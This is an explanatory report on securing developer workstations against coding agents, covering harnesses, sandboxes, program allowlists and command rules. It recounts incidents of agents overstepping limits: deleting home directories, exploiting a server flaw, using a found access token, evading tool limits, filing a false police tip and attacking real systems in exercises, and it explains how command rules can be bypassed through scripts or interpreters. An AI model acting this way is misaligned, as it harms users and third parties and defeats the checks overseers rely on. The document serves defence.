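# Hardening developer workstations against autonomous coding agents

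## What a coding agent can do on a developer's machine

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly reading files, running commands and acting on the results. The developer describes the task in ordinary language, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and the agent works on its own until it has something to report. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Some agents run on cloud machines, but many run on the laptop where the developer stores passwords and unfinished code and is logged in to accounts.

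Security staff call a developer's laptop an endpoint, meaning a device that people work on, as opposed to a server or network equipment. Hardening an endpoint means changing its settings and software so that less can go wrong on it. Companies have done this for decades, mostly to protect against malicious software and employees they could not trust. A coding agent fits neither description well because it runs with the developer's consent and works on the developer's task, but it can still do damage, such as deleting the wrong directory.

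### From a request to a command

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the program on the developer's machine that passes the model's commands to the operating system and returns the output. The model usually runs in its provider's data centre and can only produce text, which the harness acts on to change files on the machine.

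Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small request through OpenAI's harness. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the text file that describes a project. The harness adds a good deal to that request before sending it to the model: standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may write to and when the user must give permission, and the name of the current directory and shell. (A shell is the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs.)

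The model's first reply contains a structured request to use the tool named "shell". The request specifies the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the directory to run it in. Nothing has happened on the laptop yet. Depending on its settings, the harness then runs the command, asks the user for permission or refuses. If it runs the command, it adds the output to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The next reply may request an edit to the file. The cycle repeats until a reply contains only a message for the user, and then it is the developer's turn again.

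Almost all the information the model has about the machine is the text its tools return. A list of file names does not show that one folder holds the only copy of last month's test data, so a plan that looks sensible in the conversation can rest on wrong assumptions about what is on the disk. The tools also return text written by strangers, such as web pages, bug reports and package documentation. An attacker can plant instructions in that text to redirect the agent, which is called prompt injection.

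A coding agent can do almost any job with only a shell tool, because the model can use the shell to write a Python script in one step and run it in the next. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, has only a shell, yet Barbaste and colleagues place its reported results on a standard set of programming tasks in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. A list of an agent's tools therefore gives little idea of what it can do.

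Bolin mentions that a model could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, but most turns are much shorter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about twelve for expert users and five for novices. Anthropic also had a model read the transcripts and attribute each decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, which include choosing which commands to run.

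### Whose permissions the command has

An operating system runs every program under a user account and checks that account's rights when the program opens a file. A program normally runs under the same account as the program that started it. The harness the developer starts, the shell the harness starts, and the commands the shell starts, such as `cat` or `rm` (which deletes files), therefore all run as the developer. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that by default OpenAI's agent "can do everything the user can do".

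User accounts mainly protect people from each other. By default, one Windows user cannot read another's profile folder. A user's files have much less protection from programs that the same user runs, because the system treats whatever those programs do as the user's own actions.

The usual way to narrow an agent's rights is a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits what a process and all its child processes can read, write or connect to. With its sandbox on, Codex in its default mode can read files almost anywhere but can write only in the workspace, the project directory it is meant to work in. Its commands have no internet access unless the user grants it. These limits protect better against damage than against disclosure, because whatever a command prints goes to the model provider with the next prompt. If a command displays a password file, the passwords leave the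 laptop even though the command had no network access.

Sandboxing varies widely between products. In Barbaste and colleagues' comparison, Codex and Gemini CLI come with sandboxes for three operating systems. Claude Code's was optional in the March 2026 code they examined, and the coding agents Aider, Pi and OpenCode had none. Even when an agent has a sandbox, it may cover only some of the agent's tools. Eight of the eleven systems compared accept extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services such as databases. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool Codex provides, and that MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

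Users can also turn off the restrictions. A full-access mode is any setting that runs the agent without approval prompts, whatever the product calls it. In Codex, the full-access setting also removes the sandbox's restrictions. In September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox, so Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including harmless reads, or switch to full access.

### What a developer's account holds

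The damage an agent can do depends on what the account it runs under can reach, and a developer's account can reach a lot. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises developers to block agents' access to credential stores, SSH keys and cloud configuration. The table lists other things the same account can typically reach.

| What the account holds | Where it usually sits | What a mistaken command could do |
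|---|---|---|
| Source code and its history | Project folders, including the hidden `.git` folder | Overwrite files, delete branches |
| Uncommitted work | The same folders | Destroy the only copy |
| SSH keys, which open servers and code-hosting accounts without a password | `~/.ssh` | Change a remote server, push code to a shared repository |
| Cloud tokens | Settings folders such as `~/.aws` and `~/.kube` | Delete machines or databases in the company's cloud account |
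| Project secrets, such as database passwords | `.env` and `.pem` files | Show them to the model provider, publish them with the code |
| Browser sessions | Cookie files in the browser's profile | Act on websites as the logged-in developer |
| Synchronised folders | Cloud-drive directories | Delete colleagues' copies too |

Uncommitted work is the easiest of these to lose for good. Git, the version-control system most developers use, can restore only versions it has stored, which may not include a morning's edits. The same applies to files that developers tell Git to ignore by listing them in `.gitignore`. They list their `.env` files there to keep passwords out of the shared history, but OWASP warns that this does not stop an agent from reading the files directly from disk.

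Keys and tokens extend the agent's reach beyond the laptop. A company that backs up every workstation can still lose a test database if the agent uses a cloud token on one of them to delete it. A passphrase on an SSH key may not stop the agent from using the key, because many developers unlock it once in the morning and leave it in a background program that lets any of their processes use it.

### Why these machines were hard to protect already

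An administrator can limit an accountant's laptop to the dozen or so programs it runs every day and block new installations, and the accountant may hardly notice. A developer could not work under those rules. Each build of a project produces a new program with no publisher's signature and no reputation to look up. Package managers download other people's code all day, and some packages run their own scripts during installation. Normal development work can therefore look a lot like an attack.

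Many developers also have administrator rights, because they install drivers, attach debuggers or run containers. Before a command can use those rights, Windows normally shows a consent dialog, and macOS and Linux normally require a password through a program called `sudo`. The same checks apply to an agent's commands unless the developer started the agent from a terminal running as administrator or set `sudo` to skip the password. These checks protect the system more than the developer, because deleting everything in the developer's home directory takes no administrator rights.

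Writing a security policy is already difficult for an ordinary program, and it is harder for an agent. A policy usually fits a particular program, whose author knows what it is for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with Android apps, whose developers choose from a fixed set of permissions and present them to the user at installation. With an agent "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a request in ordinary language that can change a minute later. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker, which justifies write access to one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which justifies only read access.

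Wiesen's team considered isolating Codex with AppContainer, a Windows feature for apps that can state in advance exactly what they need. The team judged the isolation strong but suited to much narrower work, because Codex runs shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else the task turns out to require.

### How many people use agents, and for how long

Vendors' user counts depend heavily on what they include. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), published on 2 June, reported more than 5 million weekly users for Codex alone, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), said that OpenAI announced over 35 million at the end of September for Codex and another product, ChatGPT Work, combined. The combined figure does not show how many people use Codex to write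 software.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of survey respondents used agents daily at work in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers, the figure was 40%. Adoption inside companies is less even. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics contracted by OpenAI, found that 17.3% of active users on business and enterprise accounts had used Codex in the preceding 28 days.

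People who use agents leave them running for long stretches. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Johnston and colleagues measured how long the agents themselves ran. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours, and employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached an average of about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, because they have no usage limits and know the product unusually well. Outside the company, the median user runs Codex only occasionally. But about a third of users on organisational accounts had at least two agents working simultaneously at some point in the week studied, and at OpenAI 28.6% of users had five or more.

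Users are also giving agents larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small sample of individual accounts. The share of users who sent at least one request that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A developer who gives several agents a day's work each is unlikely to read every command the agents run.

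### Where a security team can step in

Better training makes harmful commands rarer but cannot rule them out. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model trained never to do something will comply only with some probability, which varies with the input and the context. By Anthropic's averages, a typical session has about four prompts and ten actions per prompt, or about 40 actions. If one action in 10,000 were harmful (an invented rate, for illustration), a team that ran 250 sessions a week could expect one harmful action every week. This risk is the reason for controls outside the model, which act at different points in the agent's loop.

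An approval prompt lets the developer accept or refuse a command before it runs. Some products instead use an automated reviewer, a separate model that approves or denies the agent's proposed actions. A command rule is a harness setting that lets commands matching a pattern run without a prompt. A program allowlist usually works in the operating system instead, and lets only the listed programs run on the machine.

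A sandbox limits which files and connections a running command can access. Egress control, which can be part of a sandbox or separate from it, limits which outside network destinations a process can reach. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on the device and alerts on or blocks suspicious behaviour. Backups let the developer restore files after a command destroys them, provided the command could not also reach the backup.

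## How an error-prone agent differs from malware and from an insider

Most of these controls predate coding agents, and some work only if the threat behaves like an attacker. Whether they work on a coding agent depends partly on why the agent does damage.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote Git repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live production database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated reviewer for its coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

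An overeager action is a harmful step the agent takes to help with the task, beyond what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hits a login error and searches configuration files for another token that might work. An honest mistake is a harmful step the agent takes because it misjudges what the step will affect, such as deleting a shared database that it took for a test copy. The other two causes of harm are prompt injection and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

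The error-prone agent considered here does harm only through overeager actions and honest mistakes. It means well only in the sense that its actions aim at the user's task. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to the same two causes because it had real examples of both from internal testing, and wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice. However, Anthropic also describes agents altering records and hiding a code change in test scenarios from July 2026, so misalignment is not a purely theoretical cause of harm.

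An overeager agent may correctly predict what a command will do but lack permission to run it, while an agent making an honest mistake may have permission for the step it thinks it is taking. Clearer labels on shared resources would therefore help with mistakes, while overeager agents need clearer limits on the task. Many real cases involve both problems. When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", it searched the cluster, guessed that the user meant the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it without asking. Anthropic classifies the branch deletions as overeager behaviour, although they began with a misread instruction.

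### Four accounts of deleted files

In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of one user's Mac by running `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` (quoted in Willison, 2025). `rm -rf` deletes folders and their contents without asking for confirmation. The first three folders are relative paths, which would normally point inside the project. The shell replaces `~` with the path of the user's home directory before `rm` starts, so `rm` also received the folder that holds the user's documents, settings and usually their projects.

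The evidence for this case is one user's log and Claude's later reading of it, which described the last argument as an accident. The log is good evidence of what ran but weak evidence of why the model wrote `~/`, and Willison's post does not include the user's original request. A mistake is still the most likely explanation.

OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 16 July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that the model tried to override `$HOME`, the variable that contains the path of the home directory, to define a temporary directory, then made "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home directory. Many programs use `$HOME` to decide where to keep their settings, so developers sometimes point it at a temporary folder during a test to protect the real settings, then delete the folder. The mistake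 happened most often in full-access mode with both the sandbox and the automated reviewer off.

Sottiaux did not explain how the override failed. The harness may have started a new shell for each command. A variable set in one shell disappears when that shell closes, so a later command to delete `$HOME` would use the original path. The command would look correct to anyone who assumed the override still applied.

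A user of Google's Antigravity, another coding agent, reported an even larger loss in a forum post of July 2026, *CRITICAL BUG*. The user had asked the agent to stop a download job, delete the working folders it had created in that session and start again. The user posted a message in which the agent gave the command it had run as `rmdir /s /q \`. On Windows, a backslash alone means the top level of the current drive, and the command deleted files across the C: drive.

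This too is one user's account, and it changed as the discussion went on. The user first said that decades of files were unrecoverable, then wrote that cloud copies had saved most of them. In the first post, the user also blamed the agent for running the command without confirmation, but later said that the tool often asked for permission and that they habitually granted it. It is unclear, then, whether the user approved the deletion.

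The developer Sebastien Guillemot (2026) lost a home directory in August while trying to stop agents from filling the disk with temporary files. Guillemot asked Claude Fable to give each agent a part of `/tmp`, the folder for such files, that would empty itself. Fable proposed a script to avoid deleting the files of agents that were still running. Guillemot called the script over-complicated. Without being asked, Fable then began an adversarial review of its own design, looking for ways it could fail.

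The review set off Fable's safety filter twice, and the system switched first to Claude Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 found that a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside `/tmp` could lead the cleaning script to delete data elsewhere. The model wrote a new script that was supposed to delete only what was in `/tmp`, but when it tested the script by trying to delete the home directory, the script deleted nearly everything except `/tmp`.

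If Guillemot's thread is accurate, both causes contributed. Nobody had asked for the review or for a test on real files. The model was also wrong about its script, and its test was safe only if the script already worked. It could have run the same test on a disposable folder outside `/tmp`. The thread is again one user's account, but it describes the steps in more detail than the other public reports.

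In all four accounts, deleting something was a normal part of the work. Three of the agents deleted the wrong location. The fourth, Guillemot's, deliberately targeted the home directory and relied on a safeguard that failed. A sandbox that allowed writes only in the workspace would have limited each loss to that workspace. These accounts cannot show how often such deletions happen, because people publish the spectacular ones.

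### Agents that work around a restriction

None of those agents was trying to get past a refusal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes agents that did try to, on real websites. It groups the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool.

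*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary by 박정환, gives the details. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public tool for a scientific analysis. When the tool returned an error, the model used a command injection flaw to run the calculation on the university's server. Command injection means sending a website input that its software mistakenly executes as a command. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly from the server. Several models hit a limit on the length of web addresses and used a free service to shorten them.

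In one of the form cases, a model sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was trying to finish a form-filling task, but the phrase "means well" fits this case poorly because the police still received false information.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that a model that cannot complete a task as given goes around the restriction instead of stopping. Most of the cases are therefore overeager actions. Anthropic thinks some of them might not have happened if the tasks had specified the targets, permitted actions and network limits, though it notes that real users give vague tasks every day. Training may also contribute, because a model that is accidentally rewarded for using a loophole in one exercise can learn to look for loopholes elsewhere.

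The report does not give enough information to estimate how common the behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic was investigating its own products and did not say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs were affected. Many cases came from evaluations, in which Anthropic runs the same task hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behaviour shows up. The cases it described in detail were mostly web tasks, not programming on a laptop. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked.

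In more serious incidents, it is harder to tell an overeager agent from a misaligned one. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

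Anthropic called this behaviour misaligned, although it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence. The problems it identified were recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing). The setting was unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Still, an agent that sticks to its task can seriously harm uninvolved people.

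### Malware, dishonest employees and careless ones

Malware is software written to do harm, usually on a machine whose owner does not want it. A security team can remove malware when it finds it, but cannot do the same with a coding agent, because the developer installed the agent on purpose and needs it for work.

A malicious employee is a closer comparison than malware, because the company has authorised the employee's access too. CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has studied programmers who attacked their employers. Their actions included obtaining credentials without authorisation and destroying data, both of which well-meaning agents have also done. The programmers' actions also included overriding security measures to hide further activity, stealing confidential information and embarrassing the organisation. A defender may be unable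 to tell from a single command whether a dishonest programmer or an overeager agent ran it.

CERT's research on careless employees comes closest to describing an error-prone agent. *Unintentional Insider Threats* (CERT Insider Threat Team, 2014) defines an unintentional insider threat as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access and who, by acting or failing to act without malicious intent, unwittingly causes harm or makes serious harm substantially more likely. The harm can be to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's assets, so the definition covers both a leaked password and a deleted database.

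The team added "unwittingly" in a revision to stress that these people largely do not know or understand the effect of their actions. An agent's honest mistake fits that description well. CERT also counts harm as non-malicious when a person knowingly breaks a rule, such as a guard who does not check every badge and lets in someone who sets the building on fire. An overeager agent that adds a "skip verification" option after a failed check is in much the same position, because it can know that it is skipping a required check.

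The agent is not an employee or contractor, as the definition requires, and many of the remedies depend on that requirement. *Unintentional Insider Threat* (Greitzer, Strozer et al., 2014) reviews the conditions that make people careless, including fatigue, stress, time pressure, heavy workloads and drugs. Agents do not get tired, but a lighter workload may help the developer who has to check their commands. The paper also lists poor directions and missing knowledge, which affect agents directly, as the vague tasks in Anthropic's October report suggest.

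Greitzer and colleagues had only 35 cases with enough detail to analyse. Accidental disclosure accounted for 49%, lost or stolen portable equipment for 28%, outsiders who got in through deception and malicious software for 17%, and lost paper records for 6%. None of these categories covers an employee who deletes the wrong files. A company that bases its defences on past staff carelessness may therefore prepare for leaks and lost laptops while neglecting the damage in the agent cases above.

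CERT's category also includes employees whom an attacker has deceived. In its larger 2014 collection, 44 of 110 cases involved phishing or other deception. The equivalent for an agent is prompt injection, which Anthropic treats as a separate cause because an attacker chooses the goal.

| | Malware | Malicious employee | Careless employee | Error-prone agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Its author intends harm | Intends harm or improper gain | Intends no harm | Pursues the user's task |
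| Concealment | Often hides | Often hides | Seldom hides beforehand, may hide a mistake afterwards | Usually leaves its commands in the session log |
| Speed | Machine speed | Human speed, unless the attack uses a script | Human speed | Machine speed, sometimes for hours |
| Reaction to being blocked | Fails or follows its author's fallback | Waits or looks for another way | May ask for help or take a shortcut | May try another route at once |
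| Deterrence | Can work only on its author | Can work | Can discourage shortcuts but not slips | Has no job or freedom to lose |

An agent's speed matters more before and after a mistake than during it, since a careless employee can delete a home directory just as fast with the same command. An employee who gets an error message may take a break or ask a colleague, which gives someone a chance to notice the problem, whereas an agent can go straight to its next attempt. The runs in Anthropic's September assessment each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

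### Whether intent matters if the answer is to block

After listing its four causes, Anthropic writes that "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action." One could conclude that a security team has no reason to care about intent. The files are gone whether a thief, a tired employee or a helpful agent deleted them. A sandbox that forbids writes outside the workspace blocks them regardless of why a program attempts them.

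Intent is also hard to establish, even for the company that trained the model. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model's behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. A control that has to determine the agent's motive before intervening would often be late or wrong.

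The objection is right for sandboxes, egress control and backups. Blocking overeager actions is harder because it requires deciding which actions are overeager. Force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, is fine if the developer asked for it and harmful if the agent did it unasked. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the user's messages to determine what the user authorised. It does not see the agent's own explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve a bad command.

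The agent's intent still matters for some other controls, and deterrence is the simplest case. The threat of dismissal or prosecution may stop a dishonest employee, but an agent has nothing comparable to lose. Such threats can still influence the developer who turns off the sandbox. In the Antigravity discussion, other users argued that anyone who gives an agent full access is responsible for the result. A company can make that a rule for its staff, but it should not expect the rule to prevent an agent's mistakes once the agent is running.

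Detection also changes if the threat is not hiding. Security teams often look for attempts to cover tracks, such as disabled logging, because honest employees have little reason to make them. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may give no such warning. It could also disable logging because the logging was causing an error, which would look like concealment. Anthropic's reviewer blocks attempts to disable logging by default. But an agent that does not hide leaves useful evidence. The user's log preserved the exact command in the December case, and Guillemot's session logs survived the deletion.

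An open record is not always reliable, though. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitors too. A detection system has to compare the agent's account with what its commands did.

Intent matters most in deciding whether to tell the agent why it was stopped. Malware has no use for an explanation, and a dishonest employee could use one to find a gap in the rules, but an agent that is trying to help can use it to choose a safer step. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks a command, the harness gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer path and not to bypass the block. According to Anthropic, an agent blocked by mistake usually finds an alternative after one retry. An agent that receives only an error message may mistake a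 deliberate limit for a fault and try to fix it.

The September experiments give some support for explaining limits to agents, since Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues to its transcripts that nobody had authorised it. But Mythos 5 responded poorly to signs that its environment was real, which is a reason not to rely on explanations alone. After Anthropic's reviewer issues three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if no user is available. This limit also helps contain hijacked agents, which might use the reasons for a denial to find a way past it.

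The two causes also call for controls of different strength. A simple check that blocks deletion of the home directory would have stopped the December command, because that agent probably didn't know what it was about to delete. An attacker could get past the same check by deleting the folders inside one at a time, and an overeager agent might do the same if it mistook the block for a technical problem. A control meant to stop overeager actions therefore has to withstand a capable agent looking for another way to finish its task.

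## Allowlisting programs and commands

The word "allowlist" refers to two different controls. With a program allowlist, the operating system or a security tool checks the file behind every program that starts, whoever starts it. With a command rule, the harness checks only the agent's commands, based on the text the model wrote.

A company's existing program allowlist mostly doesn't limit the damage an agent's commands can do, and the command rules that developers write for themselves often don't either.

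### How a program allowlist recognises a file

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the control. "Whitelist" is the older word for an allowlist. An allowlist blocks every program that isn't on it, so it can stop malware that nobody has seen before, whereas antivirus software blocks only what is known to be bad.

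The more precisely an allowlist identifies programs, the more work it takes to maintain. Identifying them by folder path takes the least work, because an administrator approves the folder once and every program in it may run, including any that someone adds later. Sedgewick and colleagues therefore consider a path very weak unless only administrators can change the folder. They also advise against relying on a file's name or size alone, because an attacker can copy both.

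A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The hash identifies one exact file, regardless of its name or location. But every update produces a new hash, and the updated program may not run until someone adds that hash to the allowlist. Someone also has to remove the old hashes, or versions with known security flaws will still be allowed to run.

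A publisher's digital signature falls between the two. An administrator who trusts a publisher has to update the list only when the publisher changes its signing key. But trusting a publisher approves all of its products, including old versions with known flaws.

Santa, a free allowlisting tool for macOS, supports several of these identifiers. Google created it in 2014 to protect its own Macs, and North Pole Security, a company founded by Santa's original creators, now maintains it. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* describes five types of rule, listed here from most specific to broadest.

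| Santa rule | What it matches | When it needs updating |
|---|---|---|
| Code directory hash | One signed version of a program | With every new version |
| File hash | One exact file | With every change to the file |
| Signing ID | One developer's program, in any version | If the developer changes the ID |
| Certificate | Everything the developer signs with one certificate | When the developer changes certificates |
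| Team ID | Everything from one Apple developer account | When the company approves a new developer |

Santa checks the rules in that order and applies the first match. An administrator can therefore allow everything from one software company with a Team ID rule and block its cloud-storage app with a signing ID rule.

If no rule matches, Santa checks the file's path against any patterns the administrator has set. After that, Monitor mode lets unknown programs run, Lockdown mode blocks them, and Standalone mode holds each one until the user approves it with Touch ID, a security key or a password. An agent cannot give Touch ID approval itself because it cannot touch the fingerprint sensor.

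### Programs that developers build themselves

Sedgewick and colleagues find allowlisting more practical on centrally managed machines that run a consistent set of applications, and they warn that it needs dedicated staff. Developers' machines are a poor fit because builds there keep producing new programs.

Santa deals with this through a compiler rule, which an administrator uses to mark a build tool as a trusted compiler. Whenever that tool finishes writing a file, Santa checks whether the file is a macOS program and, if so, creates an allow rule for it that lasts six months and works only on that machine. The developer can then run the new program even in Lockdown mode. According to North Pole Security, tens of thousands of engineers at Google worked with this arrangement.

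North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* advises administrators to put the rule on the last program that writes to the new file. For projects built with Xcode, Apple's development software, that may be the linker, which joins the compiled pieces, or `codesign`, which signs the result. Trusting `codesign` is risky because it could let any program be re-signed and run.

The automatic rule allows a program based on which tool produced it, regardless of what the program does. If an agent writes a program and a trusted compiler builds it, Santa allows it just as it would allow the developer's own work. This is hard to avoid without stopping the agent from testing its code, but it means the allowlist places almost no limit on programs the agent writes.

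### How a harness matches a command

In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(npm test *)` lets the agent run a project's tests with any options, because the asterisk matches any text, including spaces. A rule can allow a command, deny it, or make Claude Code ask the user first. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules are checked first, then ask rules, then allow rules. A user who denies every `aws` command therefore cannot make an exception for a harmless one.

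Codex checks whether a command starts with the same words, in the same order, as a rule. An allow rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, therefore covers any command that starts with those three words. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, allowing a command also lets it run outside the sandbox, so a rule that is too broad removes both the approval prompt and the sandbox.

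By default, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, similarly lets its agents run common read-only commands automatically but requires approval for risky ones such as `rm` and `del`. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

A single line can contain several commands, so all three products try to split it and check each part. Permission for `git add` then does not cover a deletion later on the same line. Codex checks the whole line as one command if it uses features such as variables, wildcards or redirection. Microsoft warns that its parser may miss some commands in a line.

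The effect of a failed match depends on the type of rule. If an allow rule misses a harmless command because the agent wrote it in an unusual way, the developer sees one extra prompt. If a deny rule misses a harmful command, another rule may let it run. Claude Code therefore matches deny rules more broadly. When a command begins by setting a variable, a deny rule still applies whatever the variable is, but an allow rule applies only if the variable is on a built-in list of safe ones.

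Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule is therefore more useful against honest mistakes than against an overeager agent.

### The same deletion as a command and as a script

An ordinary program allowlist rule can allow or block `rm`, but it does not restrict which folders `rm` deletes. In December 2025, after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac, Willison quoted the command it had run, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. Apple supplies `rm` with macOS, so its path, hash and signature would all pass the allowlist's checks. A company could not reasonably block `rm`, since developers and build tools delete files all day.

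A command rule can check the folder names, but that may not help. A rule allowing all `rm` commands would have matched this command. So would a more careful-looking rule such as `Bash(rm -rf tests/ *)`, because the command starts with `rm -rf tests/` and the asterisk matches everything after that, including the home directory. Codex rules have the same weakness because they compare only the start of a command, and here the dangerous part came last. With no allow rule, Claude Code's manual mode would have asked the developer, who would then have had to notice the two characters at the end of the line.

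A better check has to work out what the arguments refer to, as Claude Code now does for `rm` and `rmdir`. Anthropic's list of critical paths includes the top level of the disk, the home directory and the working directory. If Claude Code detects that either command would remove a critical path, no allow rule can approve it. By default, the terminal shows a prompt even in full-access mode (a separate setting controls the sandbox), and Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The check would very likely have caught the December command, though Anthropic says it can miss some commands.

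Santa can also examine a program's arguments if an administrator writes a rule in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions. Such a rule could block `rm` when the home directory is among its arguments. The rule would check the real path that `rm` receives, whereas a check on the command's text might find only `~`. Santa normally caches its decision about a program, but it has to evaluate a rule that reads arguments each time the program starts. North Pole Security warns that too many such rules can slow a machine down, especially if they apply to programs that run often.

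The agent could also write the same deletion as a Python script, `cleanup.py`, and run `python cleanup.py`. It might do so for an innocent reason, such as having many folders to go through. Python can delete files directly, without starting `rm`.

The program allowlist permits this too, because the program that starts is Python, which the company has approved because its developers need it. Santa does not check the script. North Pole Security's *Known limitations* explains that Santa's developers did not think managing scripts was worth the administrative work, and that blocking the temporary scripts some applications use could cause problems. Sedgewick and colleagues found that some other products could approve individual scripts. Others could only allow or block a whole scripting language, generally by blocking its interpreter, and a team that writes Python could not accept a block on Python.

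The command rule can check only one argument, the script's file name. A rule that allows Python commands lets the script run, and a rule that denies `rm` does not match. The critical-path check and the CEL rule do not help either, because both examine `rm`, which the script never runs. Claude Code users can also forbid the agent to read or edit particular files, but those rules cover the harness's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises. They do not apply to a Python script that opens files itself.

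The exact mistake made in December is less likely in a script, because Python treats `~` as an ordinary character unless the program explicitly expands it to the home directory. But scripts can go wrong in other ways, as the one that emptied Guillemot's home directory did.

Two of the other deletions described earlier would have been hard to catch even without a script. The Antigravity user's files disappeared after the agent ran `rmdir`, which is built into the Windows command shell, so there is no separate `rmdir` program for an allowlist to block. In the GPT-5.6 cases, the model had tried to change the variable `$HOME`. If its deletion command contained only the variable's name, the command's text would not have shown which folder the variable pointed to.

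### Programs that run whatever they are given

Python, Node (which runs JavaScript), and the shell are interpreters, programs that run whatever code they are given. Someone who approves an interpreter by name therefore knows almost nothing about what it will do. This is the main weakness of both kinds of allowlist.

Many development tools can also run other commands, even though they don't look like interpreters. Anthropic's example is `devbox run`, which runs another command inside a prepared environment. A rule that allows `devbox run` followed by anything also allows commands that delete files. Anthropic recommends including the inner command in the rule, as in `devbox run npm test`.

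A rule that allows `npm test` may be broader than it looks, because the command runs whatever the project's `package.json` file defines as its tests, and the agent can usually edit that file. Allowing the command therefore means trusting both the current tests and any that the agent writes later.

Command rules work best when the second or third word of a command determines what it does. One rule OpenAI uses for its own staff lets Codex view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without approval. Another allows the `get`, `describe` and `logs` functions of `kubectl`, a tool for managing groups of servers. These functions only read information, so they are unlikely to destroy data, but they can disclose it. For example, `kubectl get` can display stored passwords if the developer's account has access to them.

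### How command rules become too broad

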